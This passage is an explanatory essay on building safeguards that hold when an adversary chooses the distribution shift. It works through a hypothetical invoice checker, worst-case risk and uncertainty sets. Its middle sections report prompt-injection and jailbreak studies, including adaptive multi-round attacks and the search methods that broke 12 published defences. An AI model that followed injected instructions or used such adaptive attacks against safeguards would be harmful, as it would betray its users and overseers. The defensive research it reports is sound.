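# Designing interventions that hold when an adversary chooses the distribution shift

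## Environments, adversaries and interventions

Developers usually test a machine-learning system on examples from much the same source as its training data. The system is then used under different conditions, such as in another hospital, in a later year, or in a country with other customers. Researchers call this difference a distribution shift. Most shifts are unintended, but sometimes an adversary chooses conditions because the system fails under them. For example, a spammer rewords a message until the filter lets it through, or a fraudster works out which claims an insurer pays without further review.

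A safeguard against an adversary who chooses the distribution shift must still work after the adversary has examined it and responded. Statisticians, computer-security researchers, game theorists and causality researchers have worked on parts of this problem using different vocabularies. As a result, the same idea often has two or three names, and "intervention" has two quite different meanings.

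### Environments and shifts

Suppose a system predicts an outcome Y from inputs X. For a spam filter, X is the message and Y is whether it is spam. The training distribution, P, gives the probability of each combination of X and Y among the examples from which the system learns. The test distribution, Q, does the same for the cases the system meets afterwards, whether in testing or in live use. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual definition, which is that a distribution shift exists whenever the joint distribution of X and Y differs between training and test. This broad definition covers a change in the inputs alone, as when a classifier that learned chairs and bicycles from photographs has to recognise them in paintings. It also covers a change in what the inputs imply about the outcome.

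An environment is the set of conditions that generate the inputs and outcomes. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) treat environments as different circumstances in which the same variables are measured, such as different places, times or measuring instruments. They imagine a classifier trained to tell cows from camels using pictures in which most cows stand in green pasture and most camels in desert. The classifier relies on the landscape and misclassifies a cow on a beach. If 80% of the cow pictures from one country and 90% of those from another show green pasture, the two sets come from different environments, and a collection of beach pictures would come from a third.

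A probability distribution usually describes an environment well enough. But an attacker who carefully composes a single message is not sampling from a distribution, so a set of possible inputs describes that environment better. For example, *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) assumes that training examples come from a distribution P, while test inputs can be anything.

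Comparing systems also requires a measure of failure. θ stands for everything the defender decides about a system, including any safeguards around it. The loss ℓ(θ, X, Y) measures how badly that system does on one case. When a decision is either right or wrong, the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, so the expected loss is the error rate.

### An invoice checker

In a hypothetical example of these definitions, a firm uses an AI system to check its suppliers' invoices. The system pays the invoices it accepts and rejects the rest, without human review. It errs when it pays an invoice it should have rejected or rejects one it should have paid. Past invoices fall into four types, and the system's error rate depends only on the type, so within a type it misjudges honest and fraudulent invoices equally often.

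| Type | Share of past invoices | Share misjudged | Contribution to average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.1% | 0.070% |
| B | 25% | 0.5% | 0.125% |
| C | 4.9% | 2% | 0.098% |
| D | 0.1% | 40% | 0.040% |
| All | 100% | | 0.333% |

Each entry in the last column is the product of the two before it, and their sum is the average error:

0.70 × 0.1% + 0.25 × 0.5% + 0.049 × 2% + 0.001 × 40% = 0.333%

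So the checker misjudges about one past invoice in 300. It does very badly on type D, but type D is so rare that it adds less to the average than any other type. In the terms above, P is the mix of past invoices, and 0.333% is the expected loss under P.

### The adversary and the shift set

An adversary is a party that chooses the shift, within its powers, to make the system fail. For the firm, this might be a supplier who bills for goods that never arrived. NIST (2025), the American standards agency, classifies attackers on machine-learning systems by their goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. An adversary's capabilities determine which environments it can bring about. The supplier can perhaps choose what type of invoice to send, but cannot control other suppliers' invoices.

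The shift set, U, contains all the environments that the defender assumes the adversary can bring about. Statisticians call it the uncertainty set or the ambiguity set. It might contain every distribution within some distance of P, or every distribution that a particular kind of change could produce. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, points out that too large a set makes the task impossible, because it includes environments where the labels are arbitrary, while too small a set may leave out the shift that matters in use. In Goldwasser and colleagues' main result, the adversary chooses only the inputs, so the problem is less hopeless than it may appear. The correct answers still come from one unknown function of limited complexity, the same in training and in testing, so the training data still carry information about the correct answers in testing.

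### Two meanings of "intervention"

People who protect systems use "intervention" to mean a protective measure. The British AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* describes safeguards against misuse as technical interventions that developers use to stop users from getting harmful information or actions out of a model. In this sense, an intervention is a change the defender deliberately makes to a system, its surroundings or a decision rule to secure a stated property. For example, the firm intervenes if it routes every type D invoice to a clerk.

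In the study of causation the word means something else. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, use it for an external change to the process that generates the data. A hard intervention, which they write do(X = x), forces a variable to take a fixed value. A soft one replaces the probabilities by which the variable gets its value. Nobody need be protecting anything. Singh, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Under Adversarial and Interventional Shifts*, give a medical example in which doctors prescribe drugs by age and the drugs work differently at different ages. Between a large city hospital and a small rural one, the ages of the patients differ. If Z is age, P(Z) its distribution in the city and ν(Z) its distribution in the country, then the rural environment is

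Q = ν(Z) × P(everything else | Z)

Only the first factor is new. Patients of a given age get the same drugs as before, with the same results.

The invoice example has the same structure. If fraudsters send more invoices of type D, they change how the variable "type" gets its value, and the four error rates stay where they were. (That is itself an assumption about their powers. A supplier who could forge an unusually convincing type D invoice would change the error rate too.)

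From here on, "intervention" means a measure the defender takes, and "causal manipulation" means a change to how one variable in a causal model is generated. A single act can be both, because the first term refers to the act's purpose and the second to its mechanism. For example, if the firm stops accepting type D invoices, it intervenes and also manipulates the variable "type".

Arjovsky and colleagues treat each causal manipulation as the source of a new environment and look for an invariant representation, a summary of the inputs whose relation to the outcome stays the same across all environments. Describing shift sets in terms of manipulations is convenient because it makes clear what changes and what does not. But Richens and Everitt name two kinds of shift that manipulations do not naturally express. The first is a change in which variables exist. The second is selection bias, where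 the way cases enter the data makes them unrepresentative, as in an archive that kept only disputed invoices.

### The order of moves

In ordinary testing the environment comes first. Someone fixes Q, or a list of several test distributions, and then measures the system by its expected loss:

R(θ, Q) = E_Q[ℓ(θ, X, Y)]

Here E_Q is the average over cases from Q. Q does not change when the designer tries a different θ. Average-case performance is this quantity for one distribution, or its average over the fixed list.

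With an adversary the sequence runs the other way. The defender commits to θ, the adversary observes θ, and only then does the adversary choose Q from the shift set. The quantity that matters is now the worst-case risk:

W(θ) = sup { E_Q[ℓ(θ, X, Y)] : Q ∈ U(θ) }

The supremum, "sup", is the highest expected loss that any environment in the set produces, or the value the losses approach from below if none reaches it. A defender who wants the best guarantee picks the θ that minimizes W(θ). Singh and colleagues interpret this kind of formula as a game between one player who chooses θ to minimize the loss and another who chooses Q to maximize it.

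In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a move and a follower responds. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), a survey from a Bayesian point of view, credits Brückner and Scheffer with introducing the game to prediction in 2011, and contrasts it with a version in which both sides move at once. The order of moves affects how an experiment is run. In *Gradient Methods for Solving Stackelberg Games* (2019), a learner fits a regression model on two thirds of the data. The adversary sees the fitted weights and uses them to alter the remaining third, and the experimenters measure the error on the altered cases. Measuring the error on that third before it was altered would assess average-case performance instead.

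Moving first puts the defender at a disadvantage because they cannot see the environment before choosing θ to fit it. For a fixed shift set, the best loss they can guarantee by moving first is at least as high as the loss they would face if the adversary moved first, and it is often higher. The adversary can also know more than the defender. *Strategic Decision Focused Learning* (2026) gives the example of a game ranger who must assign patrols based on a prediction of where the elephants are. In the worst case, the poachers know both the ranger's plan and the herd's true location. The invoice firm is in a similar position, since a supplier knows whether its own invoice is honest.

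In Brückner and Scheffer's game, the defender has to know what the attacker wants and what each attack would cost in order to predict the response. W(θ) doesn't require this knowledge because it treats the adversary as wanting to maximize the defender's loss. Real fraudsters want money, and the most profitable attack may not be the one that hurts the firm most. Whatever they want, the loss cannot exceed W(θ) as long as they stay within the shift set. But W(θ) is somewhat pessimistic about adversaries whose interests only partly conflict with the defender's.

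The shift set is written U(θ) because the intervention can change what the adversary can do. If the firm starts requiring a purchase order for type D invoices, a supplier without one can no longer submit them. If it starts accepting scanned documents, any supplier with image-editing software can submit altered ones. Wang, Wang and Johansson (2026), in *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation*, study a statistical version of this dependence. Their main example is credit scoring, where applicants adjust their finances to suit the scoring rule. The applicants are not strictly adversaries, since they want loans and don't care whether the model fails, but their reactions still shift the data. The paper's shift set is a ball of distributions around the data that results from deploying the current model, so changing the model affects the worst-case loss through both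 its decisions and the shift set.

Wang and colleagues show that, under certain smoothness conditions, a defender who keeps retraining on new data settles on a model that is the best response to the shift set it produces. That model may not have the lowest worst-case risk. To find the one that does, the defender would have to anticipate how people would react to models that nobody has yet deployed.

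### What the adversary knows

The step in which the adversary observes θ is based on Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. People now apply the principle to security in general by assuming that the attacker knows the design.

Attackers often do not know the system they are attacking, but Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) gives two reasons to assume that they do. First, if the enemy is unsure which of three ciphers is in use, one can treat the choice of cipher as part of the key. Second, the assumption is "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", since a system's users must expect the enemy to find it out eventually. That seems right for the invoice checker, because a supplier can send in invoices and see which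 ones get paid without needing to steal the model.

*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) grants that, of two equally well-built systems, the one with the hidden design may be harder to attack because the attacker must first discover how it works. But it argues against relying on secrecy because, over decades, opacity has tended to weaken systems indirectly. The firm may therefore keep its checker confidential, but it should not count confidentiality as part of the guarantee.

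*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences of machine-learning models, allows a defence to keep small secrets from the adversary if the defender can easily replace them after a leak and the adversary cannot extract them by querying the system. A cryptographic key qualifies, as does a random choice that the system makes afresh each time, provided the adversary is assumed to know the probabilities. For example, if a clerk re-examines a random sample of invoices, a fraudster may know the sampling rate without knowing which invoices the clerk will pick. The cut-off score above which the checker pays is a poor secret, because a fraudster can discover it through repeated submissions.

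### When an intervention is valid

An intervention is valid if its stated property holds in every environment of the shift set, including those that the adversary chooses after seeing the intervention. If the property is that the expected loss stays at or below some limit c, this means W(θ) ≤ c. A valid intervention can become invalid if the shift set is enlarged or the limit is lowered, so calling an intervention "robust" is not very informative without naming the set and the property.

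"Valid" has a different meaning in the causal literature. Arjovsky and colleagues call a causal manipulation valid if it leaves the outcome predictable, which requires, among other conditions, that the average outcome given its direct causes stay the same. Their definition restricts which environments to consider. Here, validity is a test that the defender's measure passes or fails once those environments are settled.

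The AI Security Institute advises developers to begin an evaluation by writing down what their safeguards must achieve, and recommends that they also state which threat actors they have in mind and what they are assuming. The invoice firm could write that no single supplier can collect more than a certain sum a month for goods it never delivered. This must hold whatever types of invoice the supplier sends and however well it knows the checker, provided that it cannot alter the firm's own records. The limit on the sum defines the property, the types of invoice and the proviso about records define the shift set, and the clause about knowing the checker applies Kerckhoffs's principle.

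## Why good results on shifted data do not show security

Because a system may do worse on unfamiliar data, many developers also test it on data that differ from the training data. A good result is evidence that the system copes with change, but it is much weaker evidence that the system can withstand an adversary, as the invoice example shows.

Suppose the firm buys a smaller company whose suppliers send a different mix of invoices: 50% type A, 35% type B, 14% type C and 1% type D. Type D is now ten times as common as before. The error rate within each type stays the same, so the average error becomes

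0.50 × 0.1% + 0.35 × 0.5% + 0.14 × 2% + 0.01 × 40% = 0.905%

That is nearly three times the old rate of 0.333%, but the checker still classifies more than 99 in 100 invoices correctly. The firm could reasonably accept this error rate.

A fraudulent supplier who knows the checker's weak spot sends only type D invoices, and the checker pays 40% of them. The checker is the same as before, but the supplier has picked the mix of invoices with the highest error rate.

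Neither average could have ruled this out. If type D makes up a share p of the invoices and the checker misjudges a fraction e of them, type D contributes p × e to the average error R. That contribution cannot exceed the total, so

e ≤ R / p

For past invoices the bound is 0.333% / 0.1% = 333%, which is no limit, since an error rate cannot exceed 100%. For the new mix it is 90.5%. In general, an average error of R does not limit the error in any group whose share of cases is less than R. If the checker misjudged every type D invoice, its average error on past invoices would rise only from 0.333% to 0.393%.

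Testing on more mixes does not remove the problem. A checker's average error on a mix is a weighted sum of its errors on each type, so a checker that stays below some limit on several mixes also stays below it on any blend of them. But no blend of the two mixes above contains more than 1% of type D. The firm can test type D separately once it thinks to do so, but the adversary may find a weak group that nobody at the firm has thought of.

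### Repeating a single error

Goldwasser and colleagues apply this reasoning to the extreme case. If a classifier gets even one input wrong, an adversary who can choose any input can send that one every time. The classifier's error rate is then 100%, however rare the input was in the training distribution. Only a classifier with no errors on the inputs the adversary can send avoids this.

A low error rate lengthens the adversary's search but does not bound the damage. Someone who drew invoices at random from the firm's past mix would need about 300, on average, to find the first mistake, and could then stop.

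The 40% figure for type D applies to a supplier who sends a different invoice each time without knowing which ones will pass. If the checker always gives the same verdict on the same content, a supplier who has had one fraudulent invoice paid can copy it with a new number and date. The success rate is then close to 100% until somebody notices.

Goldwasser and colleagues built a small version of this attack. They trained a classifier on handwritten lower-case letters, found letters it misread, and put many copies of them into the test set. Earlier classifiers that could decline to answer decided which inputs to decline without looking at the test inputs as a group. Such a classifier fails here because each copy looks like an ordinary letter, and only the number of copies is suspicious.

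Many errors can also occur together without an adversary. A system trained on lung scans from before 2019 may miss the signs of COVID-19, and in a pandemic it would receive many scans showing the disease at once.

### Many attempts

Even an adversary who has no known error to repeat can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

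1 − (1 − p)^k

For type D, each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.4, so the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.6^5, or about 92%. A much lower success rate only means the attacker needs more attempts. At 0.5% per attempt, an attacker has a more than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 139 attempts.

Rates that low occur in tests of AI agents, which are language models that can act, for example by sending email or editing files. Agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page or an invoice. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5%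 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants still succeeded against every model.

Real attempts are seldom independent, so the formula's estimate can be too high or too low. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports another test, by the security firm Gray Swan, in which a single strong attack succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The measured figures were 33.6% and 63%. Some tasks were probably much harder to attack than others, so attempts that followed a run of failures were also likely to fail.

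An attacker who learns from failure can do better than the formula predicts. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at ICML, tested language models against one another in 21 scenarios. The attacker saw the defender's earlier replies and could change its approach for up to 15 rounds, while the defender started afresh each round. Three models played both roles, and each of the nine attacker-defender pairings ran five times per scenario, for a total of 945 contests.

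| Defender | Attacks that succeeded in round 1 | Attacks that succeeded within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

A developer who had stopped after one round would have concluded that two of the three models were secure. Across the three models, 0.3% of attacks succeeded in the first round and 11.4% succeeded within fifteen, and the success rate was still rising when the contests ended. If the attempts had been independent and had each succeeded at the first-round rate, about 4.7% of attacks would have succeeded within fifteen rounds. That comparison is rough because only three attacks succeeded in the first round, but a control experiment on three of the scenarios is more convincing. With 15 attempts each, attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests, and attackers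 who could not see them won none.

The defender can learn from repetition too. In a further experiment, Jain and colleagues let the defending model see the earlier rounds, and successful attacks fell from 31 of 54 to 17 of 54. A firm that remembers which suppliers it has caught would benefit in the same way. Memory would help less against a fraudster who can return under a new name, a case the benchmark represents by starting each attempt fresh.

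### Averages across scenarios

As with the four types of invoice, an attacker can often choose among the 21 scenarios. On average, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were about equally secure in the benchmark. Jain and colleagues then ran a larger follow-up on scenarios where the first results had differed widely, and the differences persisted. In one, a coding assistant had to keep an earlier user's password secret, and attackers beat Opus in 30 of 60 contests, GPT-5.4 in 6 and Gemini in 3. In another, the model had to decide on a paper submitted to a conference, and an attacker could plant false claims of authority in the author's reply. Gemini failed in 26 of 60 contests, GPT-5.4 in one and Opus in none. The average of 7.9% for Opus is therefore of little use to someone who runs a coding assistant with passwords in its context.

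Attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.6 also depend on the setting. VentureBeat reported from Anthropic's own tests that prompt injection failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. If a company deploys the model in both settings, an attacker will target the graphical interface.

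Good results on ordinary tasks do not show security either. Jain and colleagues also ran a competition in which teams wrote the software around one fixed model, and found a correlation of only 0.09 between attack success and performance on harmless requests. Two teams handled about 98% of the harmless requests well, yet attackers beat one of them in 5.7% of contests and the other in 32.2%. Most teams scored close to the maximum on harmless requests, which leaves little variation to correlate with attack success. It also means that a buyer can barely distinguish the products by these scores.

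### Twelve defences that had passed their tests

The largest body of evidence on this point concerns published defences for language models. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues retested 12 of them in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025; USENIX Security 2026). Some were designed to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which users get a model to do things its developer trained it to refuse. The original evaluations had mostly used fixed collections of known attacks, or general-purpose search methods with modest computing budgets, and most had found attack success rates near zero.

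The 12 defences work in four ways. Some add instructions or markers to the model's input, and others train the model on examples of attacks. A third group puts a separate filter before or after the model. The rest rely on a check whose details are supposed to be secret from the attacker.

Nasr and colleagues define three levels of access. An attacker may know everything inside the model, may see only its outputs and the probabilities it assigns to them, or may see only its outputs. At every level the attacker has ample computing power, because the aim was to learn whether a defence could be broken, and the cost of breaking it was a separate question. Every search followed the same loop: propose an input, score the result, keep the promising candidates and try again. The researchers ran this loop in four ways:

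- Gradient methods use the model's internal calculations to work out which changes to an input would help.
- In reinforcement learning, an attacking model updates itself according to how well its earlier attempts scored. This attacker also received the methods section of the paper that described each defence.
- An evolutionary search has a language model produce variations on the best attempts so far.
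- People try to break the defence by hand.

The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The evolutionary search ran on 80 tasks from AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, and could make up to 800 queries. The table compares it with a fixed attack included in AgentDojo, on two models from 2025. Spotlighting marks the trusted parts of the text, PIGuard and Model Armor are filters, and MELON runs the agent again with a different task to check whether it takes the same actions.

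| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so anyone who added a filter and then ran that attack would have measured a 0% success rate and might have credited the filter. On Gemini, PIGuard lowered the search's success rate from 100% to 71% of the tasks, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

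More than 500 people took part in the contest, which offered $20,000 in prizes for 40 challenges. Some defences stopped most attempts. Against MELON, between 0.0% and 2.4% of submissions succeeded, depending on the model. But at least one person succeeded on each of the 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both the people and the evolutionary search attacked. The search succeeded on 69% of them, and the best individual who attempted them all succeeded on 75%.

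The average success rate of submissions also depends heavily on who takes part and how hard they try. On five of the six models, submissions succeeded more often with the PromptGuard filter than without it. The filter is very unlikely to have helped the attackers, so the difference presumably reflects who tried which challenge and how persistently.

These results do not cover designs in which the agent fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues left them out because the attacks could not have succeeded on most of the chosen tasks. The defences that failed all depended on a model to recognise or resist a malicious input. Not every real attacker would get 800 queries, but where the search succeeded, the median number of queries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and the defence.

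### An intervention that creates a new weakness

An intervention can also create a weakness while improving ordinary test results. Suppose the firm retrains its checker, which halves the error rates on types B and C but raises the rate on type D from 40% to 60%. The average error still falls from 0.333% to 0.242% on past invoices and from 0.905% to 0.878% on the shifted mix. But a fraudster who sends type D now succeeds 60% of the time, and has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts.

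In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) found something similar in language models. Models that have learned to refuse harmful requests often refuse harmless ones that sound like them, such as a question about making a realistic prop knife for a play. Steering can reduce these refusals without retraining by shifting the model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, along a direction associated with refusing or complying.

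The study applied five steering methods to four small models of up to 8 billion parameters and checked for side effects in three ways. The first tested fluency, general knowledge and mathematics. The second tested whether the model still responded safely to plainly harmful requests. The third added known jailbreak prompts before harmful requests, using 25 prompts and 100 requests.

One of the methods is designed to preserve justified refusals. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it raised compliance with a difficult set of harmless questions from 43% to 100%. General knowledge barely changed, and the share of safe responses to plainly harmful requests went from 97% to 94%, which was not a statistically significant difference. But the share of safe responses to the jailbreak prompts fell from 55% to 30%. That share fell in all 20 combinations of method and model, by 5 to 30 percentage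 points.

Goyal and Daumé looked for the reason in one model's activations. They found that harmful requests preceded by a jailbreak prompt produced activations close to those of harmless requests. A change that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests therefore also affects disguised harmful ones. They did not test much larger models, so it is unknown whether the same holds for them. Even their jailbreak check was an average over a fixed collection of prompts, and an attacker who tuned prompts to the steered model could do at least as well as that average.

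### When an average-case test is enough

Average-case tests are still useful. If the firm's mix of invoices changes because it has bought another company, 0.905% is the right error rate for planning. At 10,000 invoices a month, that means about 90 mistakes instead of 33, and the firm can use this estimate to decide how many clerks it needs to deal with complaints. An error rate of 40% would mean 4,000 mistakes, which will not happen unless almost everyone starts sending type D.

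Many real attackers also make little effort. Goldwasser and colleagues quote a 2019 study of explicit images that spammers had altered to get past detectors. The study concluded that the spammers probably used a fixed set of tricks and did not optimise against the detector. SecurityWeek reported that Google's researchers found that prompt injections on the public web were relatively unsophisticated. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Nasr and colleagues themselves say that filters are useful against opportunistic attackers. Dziemian and colleagues note that their contest gave attackers more information than attackers usually have.

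The defences have improved as well. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Anthropic's Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a separate Gray Swan test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. If the browser scenarios were a random sample of what attackers do, no successes in 129 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%, at 95% confidence, but attackers do not choose their scenarios at random.

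*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) mentions the view that a complex defence that usually works may be secure enough. This is plausible where one successful attack does little harm and the attacker cannot easily try again, but much less so for an agent that can make payments and anyone can email.

An average-case result is therefore enough when nobody gains from the system's errors and the test data resemble the changes the system will meet. It can also be enough against attackers who use a known set of tricks, provided that the test includes those tricks and the attackers do not adapt when they fail. But attackers can start adapting quickly. Google counted 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025, and the experiments above show that language models can now do the adapting.

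Attackers may also give up because failure costs them too much. Suppose a fraudulent invoice brings in $1,000 if the checker pays it, and the supplier loses an amount L if the checker catches it, for instance because the firm keeps a deposit. An attempt is unprofitable on average if

(1 − p) × L > p × $1,000

With p at 40%, the deposit has to exceed about $667. A firm that used its average error of 0.333% for p would conclude that $4 was enough.

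## Stating which shifts the adversary can choose

A designer has to specify which shifts the adversary can choose before choosing a safeguard. The invoice firm can begin by listing what a dishonest supplier controls, knows, can spend and can repeat.

What the supplier controls determines which variables can change. Here these are the type, wording and layout of its own invoices.

The more the supplier knows, the more precisely it can target the shift. In *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025) compare two adversaries who know a learner's algorithm and tamper with the sample it uses to estimate a distribution. An oblivious adversary can only change the distribution that the examples come from, while an adaptive adversary sees the examples before altering the sample. Lechner and colleagues prove that, for some families of distributions,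 a learner can tolerate additions by an oblivious adversary but not by an adaptive one. A supplier who decides once a month what mix of invoices to send resembles the oblivious adversary, while one who studies each order and tailors an invoice to it resembles the adaptive one.

What the supplier can spend determines the size of the set. Lechner and colleagues express the budget as the fraction of examples that the adversary adds or removes, and the firm can do something similar. If a supplier sends a share s of all invoices, all of type D, and the rest keep the past mix, type D's share becomes

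s + (1 − s) × 0.1%

If s is 0.9%, or 90 invoices in a month of 10,000, type D becomes ten times as common. Making it 100 times as common requires an s of 9.9%, and only a supplier who sent every invoice could make it 1,000 times as common.

Which invoices the shift set should cover depends partly on whether a supplier can repeat a successful one. A supplier who can keep resending an invoice that the checker has paid succeeds almost every time, however few invoices it sends. If the supplier is small, this barely changes the firm's total error rate, which depends on the mix of all invoices. A firm that wants to limit what any single supplier can collect therefore needs a shift set for one supplier's invoices rather than for all the invoices it receives.

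### Limiting how common each type can become

Some attackers send familiar kinds of input in new proportions but lack the volume to dominate the traffic. A bound on the density ratio, Q(x)/P(x), fits them. If ρ is the bound, the shift set is

U = { Q : Q(x) ≤ ρ × P(x) for every input x }

Here x is the type of invoice, and the error rate within each type stays the same. The worst mix in this set contains as much as possible of the type with the highest error rate, then of the next highest, until the shares add up to 100%. With ρ = 10, type D can reach 1% and type C 49%, and type B fills the remaining 50%:

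0.01 × 40% + 0.49 × 2% + 0.50 × 0.5% = 1.63%

With ρ = 100, type D can make up 10% of invoices and type C the rest, so the worst-case risk is 5.8%. With ρ = 1,000, every invoice can be type D, and the risk is 40%. If the firm's limit is 2%, the checker is valid only for the first of the three sets.

Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, in *Distributionally Robust Losses Against Mixture Covariate Shifts*, describe the same kind of set in terms of subpopulations. A distribution satisfies the bound exactly when it describes some part of the past data that makes up at least 1/ρ of the whole. The worst-case risk is therefore the average error over the worst-judged 1/ρ of past cases, a quantity known in finance as the conditional value at risk. For ρ = 10, the worst tenth of past invoices contains all of types D and C and a fifth of type B, and its average error is again 1.63%. Duchi and colleagues compute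 this without searching over distributions:

W = min over η of { η + ρ × E_P[max(r(X) − η, 0)] }

where r(X) is the expected loss on an input X. In the example the minimum is at η = 0.5%, which gives 0.5% + 10 × 0.113% = 1.63%. The formula does not require anyone to name the vulnerable groups in advance, which helps when privacy rules prevent a firm from recording them.

The result depends heavily on what the adversary can make more common. If the bound applies to individual invoices together with their outcomes, the adversary can single out the invoices that the checker misjudges and make them more common. These make up 0.333% of past invoices, so their share can grow to 3.33% when ρ is 10.

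| Largest increase, ρ | Worst-case error if only the mix of types shifts | Worst-case error if individual mistakes can multiply |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.63% | 3.33% |
| 100 | 5.8% | 33.3% |
| 1,000 | 40% | 100% |

Duchi and colleagues consider the second version too conservative for most statistical problems, because many errors are random noise. In their example, 85% of the data points lie to the right of zero and are noisy, while the other 15% lie to the left and follow a different line. Reweighting individual outcomes mostly adds weight to noisy points on the right, so the fitted line is a poor fit for the minority on the left. Reweighting by position adds weight to the minority instead. But a fraudster who resends a paid invoice is making a known error more frequent, so the last column of the table is the appropriate one for that attacker.

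### Limiting the total change

Instead of limiting each type separately, a designer can limit the total difference between Q and P. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) defines a large family of such measures, the φ-divergences. For a finite list of types with past shares above zero, they have the form

D(Q, P) = Σ P(x) × φ(Q(x)/P(x)) ≤ r

where φ is a convex function that equals zero when the ratio is 1. Taking φ(s) = s log s − s + 1 gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, (s − 1)² gives Pearson's chi-squared divergence, and ½|s − 1| gives the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that Q and P assign to any event.

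After the firm took over a smaller company, type D rose to 1% of invoices, and the new mix has a KL divergence of about 0.12 from the past mix. The set of all mixes within that distance also contains one with about 4% type D, where the average error is 2.0%. Type D is more than 40 times as common in that mix as in the past one, but the KL divergence stays small because so few invoices are involved. Sets defined by a limit on KL divergence are convenient to compute with and suit a general drift of unknown direction. They fit a deliberate attacker less well, because such a limit doesn't naturally describe what an attacker can do.

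Moment sets fix averages instead. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) uses them alongside divergence and Wasserstein sets. Suppose audits ensure that the average invoice is for $500, and the firm knows nothing else about the amounts. By Markov's inequality, at most $500/$10,000 = 5% of invoices can be for $10,000 or more. A moment set is suitable when somebody checks the attacker's total billing but not the individual invoices.

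### Inputs that never occurred before

Now suppose there is a fifth type, E, to which no past invoice belongs. It might be an invoice with a prompt injection in an attachment. Its past share is zero, so the density-ratio bound requires

Q(E) ≤ ρ × 0 = 0

Raising ρ to a million makes no difference, because a density-ratio set excludes novel attacks by construction. The firm could prove that the worst-case error is 1.63%, and the proof would remain correct even if the checker paid every type E invoice it received.

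*Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) describes this as a well-known shortcoming of some divergence sets, including those based on KL divergence. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* explains that if φ grows faster than in proportion to the ratio, as it does for KL and Pearson's chi-squared, giving any probability to an input that had none in the past makes the divergence infinite. For total variation, φ grows only in proportion, so the set can include type E. Swapping Q and P in the KL divergence also allows new types, but then no old type can disappear completely, so the set excludes a supplier who sends only type D. Many researchers also add an explicit rule that unseen inputs keep zero probability. A designer therefore has to check the exact definition as well as the name of the divergence.

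The problem also affects old but rare types if the firm estimates P by counting a sample. A type that makes up one invoice in 10,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of 10,000, and every distribution in the set would then give that type zero probability.

A contamination set is a simple way to include novel inputs. The statistician Peter Huber introduced the idea in 1964, and Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, adapt it to unbounded losses. A fraction ε of the cases can be anything at all, and the rest follow P:

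U = { (1 − ε)P + εR : R is any distribution }

The worst-case risk is then

W = (1 − ε) × average loss + ε × greatest possible loss

This suits the invoice firm because ε is the share of invoices that dishonest suppliers send. If they send 1% and the checker misjudges all of them, the firm's error rate is 0.99 × 0.333% + 0.01 × 100% = 1.33%. If they can send only the four known types, the error rate is 0.73%.

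Chen and colleagues also show how contamination relates to the other sets. Contamination lets the adversary add bad cases, while a density-ratio bound only lets it remove good ones. For example, when ρ is 10, the worst mix is what remains after deleting the best-judged 90% of past invoices. A total variation set allows both, each up to a fraction ε.

### Attackers who alter inputs

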